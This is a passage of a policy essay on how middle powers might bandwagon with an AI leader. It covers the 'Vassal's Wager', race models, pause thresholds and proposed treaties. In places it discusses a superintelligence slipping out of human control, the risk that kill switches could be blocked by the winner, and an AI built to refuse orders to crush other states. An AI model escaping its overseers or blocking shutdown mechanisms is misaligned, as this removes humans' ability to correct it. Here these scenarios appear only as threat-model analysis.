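The guarantee therefore conflicts with another part of the Vassal's Wager, because a more binding promise makes it harder for humans to correct the AI if its developers have made a mistake. Suppose such a hand-off raised the chance of a kept promise from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowered the chance of keeping control from 0.8 to 0.5. The product would rise only from 0.204 to about 0.23, while the risk of losing control, which neutral countries share, would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Another reply to Davidson similarly objected that America would have to hand over power early enough to reassure its allies, but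 late enough that doing so was not utterly reckless.

The LessWrong version of Davidson's plan suggests a two-year commitment, during which the superintelligence would refuse to help crush middle powers. This would cover an intelligence explosion driven by better software, when America could advance without many new chips. After that, America would need more hardware, and countries that supply chips would regain some leverage. But an AI powerful enough to enforce a two-year promise might also be able to make the arrangement permanent, so a temporary hand-off could require as much trust as a permanent one.

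It is also uncertain who would end up in power. One reader thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would be loyal to all Americans and to nobody else. If it answered to a small group, that group would be in charge, and the people who had made promises to foreign governments might no longer have any power.

Davidson expects the hand-off to be gradual, with no clear moment when humans lose the ability to take back control. Because middle powers lose leverage as America pulls ahead, he wants them to start now with smaller demands, such as asking to see the rules that govern AI used by the American government and asking that military AI be required to obey international law.

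### What would still hold after a victory

The guarantees differ in when they work.

| Guarantee | Before a decisive strategic advantage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Strong, because the joiner already has it | The joiner keeps it unless the winner takes it back |
| Control of chips or chipmaking equipment | Strong until the patron can replace them | Weak, except perhaps while the winner still needs more hardware |
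| Electricity for a data centre | Useful against a company, less so against its government | Weak, since the winner can do without the site or seize it |
| Shares and contracts | Courts can enforce them | They depend on the winner's respect for law |
| The option of turning to China | Useful while China remains close | None if America has won |
| Kill switches | Possible, if allies detect the breach and dare to act | Very doubtful, since the winner could probably block them |
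| An AI that refuses to crush others | Not yet needed, but allies must secure it now | Strong only if nobody can undo it |

Most of these guarantees work by threatening the winner with a loss, so they fail once others can no longer make it lose much. An AI that refuses orders is the exception, because it would limit what the winner could do. Rewarding helpers in advance is much simpler, but it doesn't protect them if the winner later decides to take the rewards back.

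Governments also invest as if they disagree about how long the first period will last. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider leverage over supply chains valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers the most. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". If both are right, a country such as the Netherlands or South Korea should soon ask for as much as it can.

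### If the gains spread widely

The argument so far assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Winter-Levy and colleagues treat this as only one of several possible scenarios, which they distinguish partly by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best AI and cheap or freely available alternatives. When progress is fast and the gap is large, the US government has both the motive and the means to restrict access. When the gap is small, a country that loses access to an American model can switch to something nearly as good, so it has less reason to seek anyone's favour.

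Promises would also be easier to trust in such a world. No patron would suddenly become invincible, and one that cheated a partner would still need other partners later. Joining early would resemble an ordinary trade agreement, in which both sides can retaliate and expect to deal with each other again.

Davidson suggests that access to AI alone might keep middle powers prosperous, because AI has to work with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI creates 100 units of new wealth, developers keep 20, and 60 per cent of the rest goes to people and firms outside the United States, the rest of the world gets 48. If developers kept 80, it would get only 12. Competition between AI companies would push the developers' share down, but robots and better models could replace much of the labour and knowledge that other countries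 contribute. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of middle powers' economies, those countries would lose diplomatic leverage even without superintelligence.

Governments could also try to spread AI capability. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal to let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht argues that middle powers should build their own frontier models together. They would still have to trust one another's promises, but no member would start out strong enough to ignore all the rest.

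## Does bandwagoning make the race faster or more dangerous?

A patron's promise can affect the race even if it is unreliable. If governments and investors believe the promise, they will help the patron now, whether or not it keeps the promise later. The effect of that help depends on whether they would have given it anyway and on how the patron's rivals respond.

### What else could be driving the race?

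The best-known alternative explanation for the race is fear of a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Suppose ψ is 0.8 and America and China each have a capability of 10. Each then has a security of 10 − 8 = 2. If America pauses to work on safety while China advances to 12, America's security falls to 10 − 9.6 = 0.4. Both countries therefore keep going, even if both would be better off slowing down together.

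This formula doesn't include countries joining an expected winner, but joining could still set off the same reaction. If partners' chips raise America's capability from 10 to 12, China's security drops to 0.4, and China has to add 1.6 to its capability to recover. Some of what looks like pure fear of a rival could therefore have started with a third country's help for that rival.

Profit could also drive the race without any bandwagoning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. They finish the last stretch of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months if a rule held them all to the pace that is best for them jointly. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the commercial prize. However, Gan assumed the 18-month pace and then set the strength of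 the contest to match it, so the model shows only that profit could explain such a race.

The remaining alternatives are copying, in which people trust the judgement of those who chose before them, and useful adoption, in which they buy AI because it does a job well. The table shows what we would expect to see if each motive were the main one.

| Main motive | If the leader's lead grows | If everyone became sure that nobody could win decisively |
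|---|---|---|
| Bandwagoning | Supporters leave the laggards for the leader | Support falls to what the leader's products are worth |
| Fear of a rival | Threatened states build up faster or help the leader's rivals | The race slows, though ordinary military rivalry continues |
| Ordinary profit | Money goes wherever returns look best for the price, often to several rivals | Little changes, unless investors were counting on a monopoly |
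| Copying | People follow their peers, even if their peers did not choose the leader | Little changes until a respected peer switches |
| Useful adoption | Customers switch only if the better model suits their work | Almost nothing changes |

As the leader's lead grows, bandwagoning draws support towards it while fear drives support away, so the direction of the shift is fairly good evidence of which is at work. It is poor evidence for separating bandwagoning from profit or useful adoption, because a bigger lead usually comes with a better product, which also attracts support.

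A better test would be news that changes who people expect to win without changing what they can buy. Suppose credible reports described a far stronger American model that its developer was not going to release. A hospital would have no reason to change supplier, but a government that was bandwagoning would have a new reason to offer Washington concessions. Investors are harder to test this way, because they might buy the developer's shares in the hope of later profits. The deals governments had made by late 2026 don't allow such a clean comparison, because most included chips or investment that the governments wanted anyway.

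### How joining could speed things up

The simplest way to speed up a leader is to give it money, chips, electricity or sites for data centres. This help makes a difference only if the leader could not have got it elsewhere. If a chip factory is already running at full capacity, selling its output to America instead of China changes who has the chips but not how many there are.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much extra chips might matter. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress. If a developer has *k* times the baseline number of chips throughout, and divides them between research and other uses in the same way,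 these assumptions imply that it finishes after *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83/√*k*.

With *k* = 1, *T* is 18 months. A developer with a quarter more chips would finish in about 16.8 months. If those chips came from an equally advanced rival, the rival would need about 19.7 months. Supporters who switched sides would therefore make the first developer finish just over a month sooner, but put it nearly three months ahead of a rival it had been level with.

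These figures depend on an assumption about the returns to computing power that nobody has measured, and they leave out everything before the takeoff period. Help that arrives years before takeoff, such as a new power station, might make it begin sooner. Still, the calculation suggests that moving support from a laggard to the leader could affect who wins more than how soon someone wins.

Governments could also loosen their rules to stay in a patron's favour. They might drop a safety test that the patron's companies dislike, or promise not to introduce one. The American statement on AI of June 2026 committed its signatories to something similar.

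Loosening rules might increase the danger more than the speed. In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories put 5 per cent of their computing power into safety and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each laboratory to raise that share to 25 per cent would reduce the chance to 53.6 per cent, while the common rule on pace would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the exact figures. If a large market such as the European Union gave up on common rules to please Washington, that could reduce safety far more than a few extra data centres would.

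### What a laggard might do

A country or company that is losing partners may hurry to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they fall behind. The 338 participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it.

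The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, and that attitudes to risk would explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

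The finding about falling behind is fairly weak. When both players had just chosen safely, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI that escaped human control could hurt everyone. Even so, the experiment gives some support to the idea that a laggard would take more risks if it lost partners.

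A laggard could also attack. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of war unless its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. The last condition requires a close race, which a successful bandwagon would end. If Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the Gulf states all committed themselves to America, Chinese leaders might conclude that they had no chance of catching up and that a limited strike or cyberattack on American data centres was their best remaining option.

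Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about preventive war. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless, although they think the danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. In RAND's collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if they are wrong. A patron that exaggerates its lead to attract supporters could therefore also frighten its rival.

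### Could a bigger lead make the leader more careful?

Bandwagoning might also make the race safer. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of its lead to spend more time on safety. If supporters join the leader, it should have more time to spare.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, provide a simple model for testing this argument. It works as follows:

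1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
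5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It can then expect about *s* − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from letting the leader win. The two are equal when

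*s* = Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which is as careful as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake it. The second team could win with a safety level of about 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If supporters increase the lead to 0.3, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of a disaster falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

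The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's argument as long as enmity stays the same, but a bandwagon could easily increase enmity. A country that sees others desert it for its rival may fear the rival's victory more. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.9 as the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33, and everyone would be in more danger despite the larger lead.

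The model is better known for its results about the number of teams and how much they know. The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because a rival is more likely to be close behind the leader. Information about the teams' positions also makes it more dangerous. When everyone knows the positions, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its own position can't tell whether cutting corners would win.

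But adding teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low, the race can also be safer if all teams know each other's capability than if each knows only its own. With two teams and full information, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a disaster from 42 to 23 per cent.

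Bandwagoning would affect both the number of teams and the size of the lead. A middle power that supports an American laboratory instead of starting its own keeps the number of teams down, and Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is usually helpful. But if governments resemble the voters in Bartels's study, bandwagons are most likely to form while the race still looks open. The leader would have little time to spare then, and supporters would want evidence of its progress, from which its rivals would also learn how close they were.

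### When a larger lead does not help

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, a state that is ahead by a score of *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leading state has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99 per cent chance if *m* is 50. Decisiveness in this sense is about how reliably a small lead wins, and a race can be decisive even if its prize is modest.

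More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can then settle who wins. Decisiveness also changes the earlier result about information. Compared with each state knowing only its own capability, full public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous when races are very decisive but safer when luck matters more. This is because states become more cautious when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety when they learn that they are closely matched.

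Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The claim was false, but American officials couldn't check it and feared they were far behind. The United States built 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Schweller credits Sputnik with winning converts to the Soviet side. It also made President Eisenhower hurry his own satellite programme, and the first American satellite followed within four months. Both cases suggest that a display of strength meant to attract supporters can also spur a rival, whether or not the strength is real.

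The model gives another reason to doubt that a lead brings safety. In it, a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's choices affect the overall risk. If a Chinese system could escape human control before America finished its own, extra caution in America would protect the world less, so America would have less reason to be cautious.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn more about a technology, and in each period they choose whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version offers a better chance of winning but a greater risk of disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

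In this model, a wider gap can make the race safer or more dangerous. A laggard waits if it is hopelessly far behind or doesn't much mind losing. If it badly wants to win and its technology might just succeed, it gambles on that technology because it expects to lose by waiting. Letting that laggard catch up can make the race safer, since it could then compete with a version it understands better. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* has no such effect when capabilities are public, because a laggard there can't win by luck.

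Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also discuss whether middle powers should help the leader or the laggard. They think either might reduce the danger if the laggard is ready to gamble. Helping the laggard catch up could make it less reckless, and pushing the leader far enough ahead could make the laggard give up. They warn against applying this too generally and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. By their reasoning, bandwagoning could be most dangerous if it increases the leader's lead, but not enough to make the laggard give up. For example, if the Gulf states sent America money but Chinese developers kept enough chips to stay in the race, China might be desperate and still capable of winning.

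The leader must also choose to use its spare time for safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for a front-runner that pauses from a position of strength, but it models two states, whereas several competing companies hold America's lead over China. In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, and when one slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less. If foreign support helped all the American laboratories equally, none would gain time over the others. Support for a single laboratory might give it more room to slow down, but the other American laboratories could then behave like desperate laggards themselves.

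None of these models includes outsiders who choose sides. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two identical racers, acknowledges that the real race may also involve companies and smaller states. This section's conclusions about joiners come from changing the size of the lead or the level of enmity by hand. A model in which joiners react to the racers, and the racers anticipate those reactions, might give different results.

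### Is there a race to join?

If China isn't trying to build superintelligence, much of the fear the race depends on may be mistaken. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat America to it. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Even the US government has been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its limits on chip exports and allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

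Mateusz reached a similar view in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, based on evidence up to early 2025, but noted that China's Communist Party had not said clearly whether it wanted an AI that could dominate the world. A secret project might also leave little public trace. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and they think China could still feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

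RAND's editors still take the race seriously, with good reason. Miles Brundage, one of their contributors, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, which would be true whatever Beijing intends. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence that requires safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

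On this evidence, the race among American companies is much better established than a race between governments for superintelligence. Countries can still bandwagon without a Chinese competitor, as long as they expect someone to win. But the weaker evidence for a government race also weakens the case, at least for now, that joining America would provoke a desperate Chinese response. Some countries could be joining America to help it win a race between governments that isn't yet real, and their help would make it real.

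Sarah Kreps, another contributor to RAND's collection, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how capable their rivals are, which a faster and more open race could shorten. If she is right, a bandwagon that made the leader's position obvious might reduce the risk of miscalculation. But her argument depends on openness, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make developers more secretive.

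*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would overpower a great power's armed forces and that states understand this. An AI that powerful would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and it could provide that much military advantage only by improving very quickly, which is when control would be hardest. Whoever controlled it could also dominate their own country. Rivals who understood its power would have a reason to attack before it was finished. A government that joins America because it expects superintelligence to be decisive should therefore expect these dangers. If it expects a weaker technology, it has less to fear from the race but also less reason to pick a side.

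The argument applies to governments that follow all of its reasoning. Many could believe only the promising half, that the winner will be very powerful. The winner may also be less powerful than they expect. Mateusz points out that America failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger, and that an American lead in AI might leave China weaker but still able to resist. Countries that had joined America early would then be on one side of a long armed standoff, without the victory they had expected to share.

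## What does bandwagoning mean for agreements to slow or govern AI?

Under an agreement to slow AI, each member gives something up because the others are doing the same. A member that expects the United States or China to win anyway has a reason to abandon the agreement early. In the worked example with five states, the reward for joining the patron shrank as more states joined. A government that suspects its partners will eventually join therefore has a reason to join first. Its partners can reason the same way, so a coalition for restraint could collapse before any member had broken a rule.

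Bandwagoning also leaves the leader with less reason to bargain, because every country that gives it chips, money or favourable laws makes it more likely to win without an agreement. Its supporters might oppose an agreement, because a country that has bet on an American victory gains nothing from a treaty that delays that victory.

Bandwagoning could help such agreements if the leading country wanted limits. The countries that follow Washington would probably sign whatever it proposed, and negotiators would have to satisfy two camps instead of dozens of governments. But Washington is currently asking other countries for fewer rules.

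### How restraint could tip

Governments also join agreements because they expect others to join. As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten identical countries are considering a treaty that takes effect once five have signed. Complying lowers a member's payoff by 3, mainly because the member loses access to the patron's best models. A working treaty raises every country's payoff by 4, whether or not it has signed, because it makes disaster less likely. Members also restrict trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 1 for each member.

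The first four countries risk nothing by signing, because the treaty isn't yet in force. The fifth brings it into force and gains 4 − 3 = 1. The sixth already gets the 4, so without the trade restrictions it would free-ride. With the restrictions, it ends up with 4 − 5 = −1 if it stays out and 1 if it signs. The pressure to sign grows with each new member until all ten have signed.

A patron that wanted to stop this would do best to act early. When four countries have signed, each of the other six would gain 1 by becoming the fifth, so the patron has to pay all six to stay out. Slightly more than 1 each is enough, or just over 6 in total. Once all ten have signed, the patron has to lure six of them away. The first to leave would fall from 1 to 4 − 9 = −5, so it would want more than 6 in compensation. If each country considered only its own departure, the six bribes would total just over 21.

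### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the group that named the Vassal's Wager, proposes a treaty along these lines. Its members would try to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, countries could show one another, without provoking Washington or Beijing, that they were willing to take part.

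Once in force, the treaty would work as follows:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop importing AI services from them. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation are the precedents.
2. The treaty defines red lines for AI research and attaches a penalty to each. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
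3. All members impose each penalty together, so that a country can foresee what crossing a line will cost and can't take its revenge on one member alone.
4. In extreme cases, members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and may claim a right of self-defence.

A country escapes the penalties by accepting a separate system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. As more countries join, those that stay out face greater losses. The proposal rests on the hope that the superpowers will eventually prefer cooperation to racing, because either could badly weaken the other by joining first and leaving it isolated.

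The population threshold may be harder to reach than the economic one. By rough 2025 figures, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world GDP but only about 9 per cent of the world's people. The European Union and India together could meet both thresholds without any other members. Without India, the rich democracies would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. India has so far gained a good deal by staying on good terms with everyone, and it would give that up by joining.

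The investment gap between the coalition and America's technology companies matters less to this plan than to plans for rival models, because the coalition only has to withhold things those companies can't easily replace, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. But the gap does determine what members would lose. Most of the best models are American, and if a country stopped importing AI services, its hospitals and companies would lose them while its competitors kept using them.

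Retaliation is a bigger problem. The export-control order of June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off foreign users within a day, and Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain over a much smaller matter than an embargo. By acting together, members can share the burden of economic retaliation, but not their dependence on the American military. South Korea and Japan rely on American protection and Brazil does not, so a threat to withdraw troops would fall on the members whose exports matter most. Washington could also offer one of them an exemption, much as Qin used bribes and promises to break up stronger alliances than this one.

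The self-defence clause could put off cautious governments, since few would want to sign a document that contemplates attacking a nuclear power's data centres. Even if they signed, the superpowers might not believe the threat.

According to the proposal, delay would weaken it. While superintelligence looks distant, diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough. Once a superpower believes that total victory is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for it, and even complete isolation may not stop it. The forecasts of November 2026 put that moment uncomfortably near. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, and this one would need the support of governments that, for the most part, have only just begun to discuss superintelligence.

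### When would a superpower choose to pause?

A coalition would need less force if the superpowers had their own reasons to stop. The philosopher Edward Roussel and six co-authors look for such reasons in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −*C*, and *C* can exceed 1 because a catastrophe may be much worse than winning is good.

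A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk, though it may still finish first. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

*C* > (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, *σ* is uncertainty about the technology, and e is about 2.72. When *σ* is large, luck matters more and cutting safety gives less of an advantage.

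Two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 can each expect a payoff of 0.5 if both pause. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent. If *C* is 1, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57, so the state races. If *C* is 2, racing is worth only 0.45, so the state pauses.

A state that expects its rival to race needs a much stronger reason to pause. The table gives both thresholds for *C*, calculated from the paper's formulas.

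| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| The same, but with a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but with more uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Leader with a 73% chance of winning, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.4 | *C* above 4.3 |
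| Laggard with a 27% chance, *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 2.8 | *C* above 13.4 |

In the first row, both states pausing and both states racing are stable outcomes when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. They pause if each trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise. If *C* is below 1.6, they race whatever they are told, and if it is above 8.9, they pause even without an agreement.

Bandwagoning affects these thresholds in two ways. Governments join a patron because they think the winner will take nearly everything, and the same belief, a high *W*, makes the superpowers harder to stop. Their help also widens the leader's lead, which can break a pause or secure it, depending on *C*. If *C* is 2, evenly matched states can sustain a pause, but a laggard with a 27 per cent chance of winning would break it, and the leader would then race too. If *C* is 5, the leader in the table pauses whatever the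 laggard does, and the laggard does best to pause too. A country that helps the leader in order to calm the race is therefore relying on the laggard to fear disaster enough to pause.

The model is highly simplified, with two players and a single choice. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although an American president also has to think about winning elections. It also assumes that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. If researchers couldn't achieve that with any amount of time, pausing would be worth less than its value in the table, and both sides might need to stop permanently.

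Governments act on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that several governments founded. But most of the government action they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked one of their main examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model, they accept that current spending and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. Still, the model shows that a pause can be in a state's own interest.

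### A deal before anyone knows the winner

The United States and China could also make a binding promise that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources, because superintelligence could create so much wealth that a fifth of it would satisfy most of what the country wants.

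The same reasoning shows why the opportunity disappears. Suppose each country values a share of the world's power at the square root of that share, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning everything would then accept any certain share above 64 per cent (0.8²), and its rival would accept any share above 4 per cent (0.2²). That leaves 32 per cent to bargain over.

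| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | Under 1% | About 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A leader that is certain to win has nothing to gain by sharing. If supporters raised the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 95 per cent, they would remove about two thirds of the room for a deal.

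A shared danger can keep a deal possible for longer. If racing carried a 15 per cent risk of a disaster that left both sides with nothing, and a deal removed that risk, a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning would accept a share of about 65 per cent instead of 90. But the leader has to believe in the danger, and the incentive disappears once a safe superintelligence exists.

Power may not be divisible as wealth is. A government with a fifth of the world's military strength could still be at the mercy of one with the other four fifths, so its share might be worth far less than the square root implies. Some leaders also want dominance for its own sake. The promise also has the commitment problem that makes the Vassal's Wager so doubtful. MacAskill and Moorhouse call making it credible "very challenging", though they think AI could help to monitor and enforce it. They also suggest that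 a front-runner could use such a promise to get others to agree to let it keep a comfortable lead, which would give it time for safety work.

Middle powers would benefit from reduced tensions, but a deal between the United States and China would not necessarily give them a share. They would have to ask for one while the superpowers still needed their chips, and Davidson wants them to bargain for access at the same point.

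### Burnham's compact

Britain has started the most ambitious diplomatic effort by a middle power so far. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact" that he wants to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four guardrails:

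- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

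This was a quick change of priorities. When Burnham was about to take office earlier in the year, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, even though the loss of access to Fable 5 had alarmed policy thinkers outside the United States. If other governments change their minds as fast, they could form a coalition sooner than its supporters expect, but they could also rush to join the expected winner.

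None of the four guardrails limits how fast anyone may develop AI or how many chips they may use, and the published plan contains no penalties. Britain can therefore promote the compact without leaving Pax Silica or giving up American models. These loose terms make the compact easy to join, but they also give countries outside it little reason to worry. The G20 works by consensus, so a single superpower could block agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, says Britain needs both the United States and China on board, whereas the middle-power treaty is designed to begin without either.

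Britain is also waiting for other countries before introducing a dedicated AI law of its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement first. A government that fears putting itself at a disadvantage has good reason to wait, but if every country waits, no country will sign first.

### What Washington and Beijing want

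The United States holds the G20 presidency until the end of 2026 and has used it to argue against new rules. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House planned to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The Thai news site RYT9 reported that G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina that month agreed a statement warning against overly strict rules for technologies such as AI. G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before then.

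Trump has also resisted calls from American companies to slow down. Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to do so in September, and he rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He probably refused more because he fears China and believes in growth than because he expects allies to keep helping.

His dealings with China have been less consistent. After a summit in Washington that September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Within a week, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

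Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but they had not defined "minimum". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it. Washington had tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more definite result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)).

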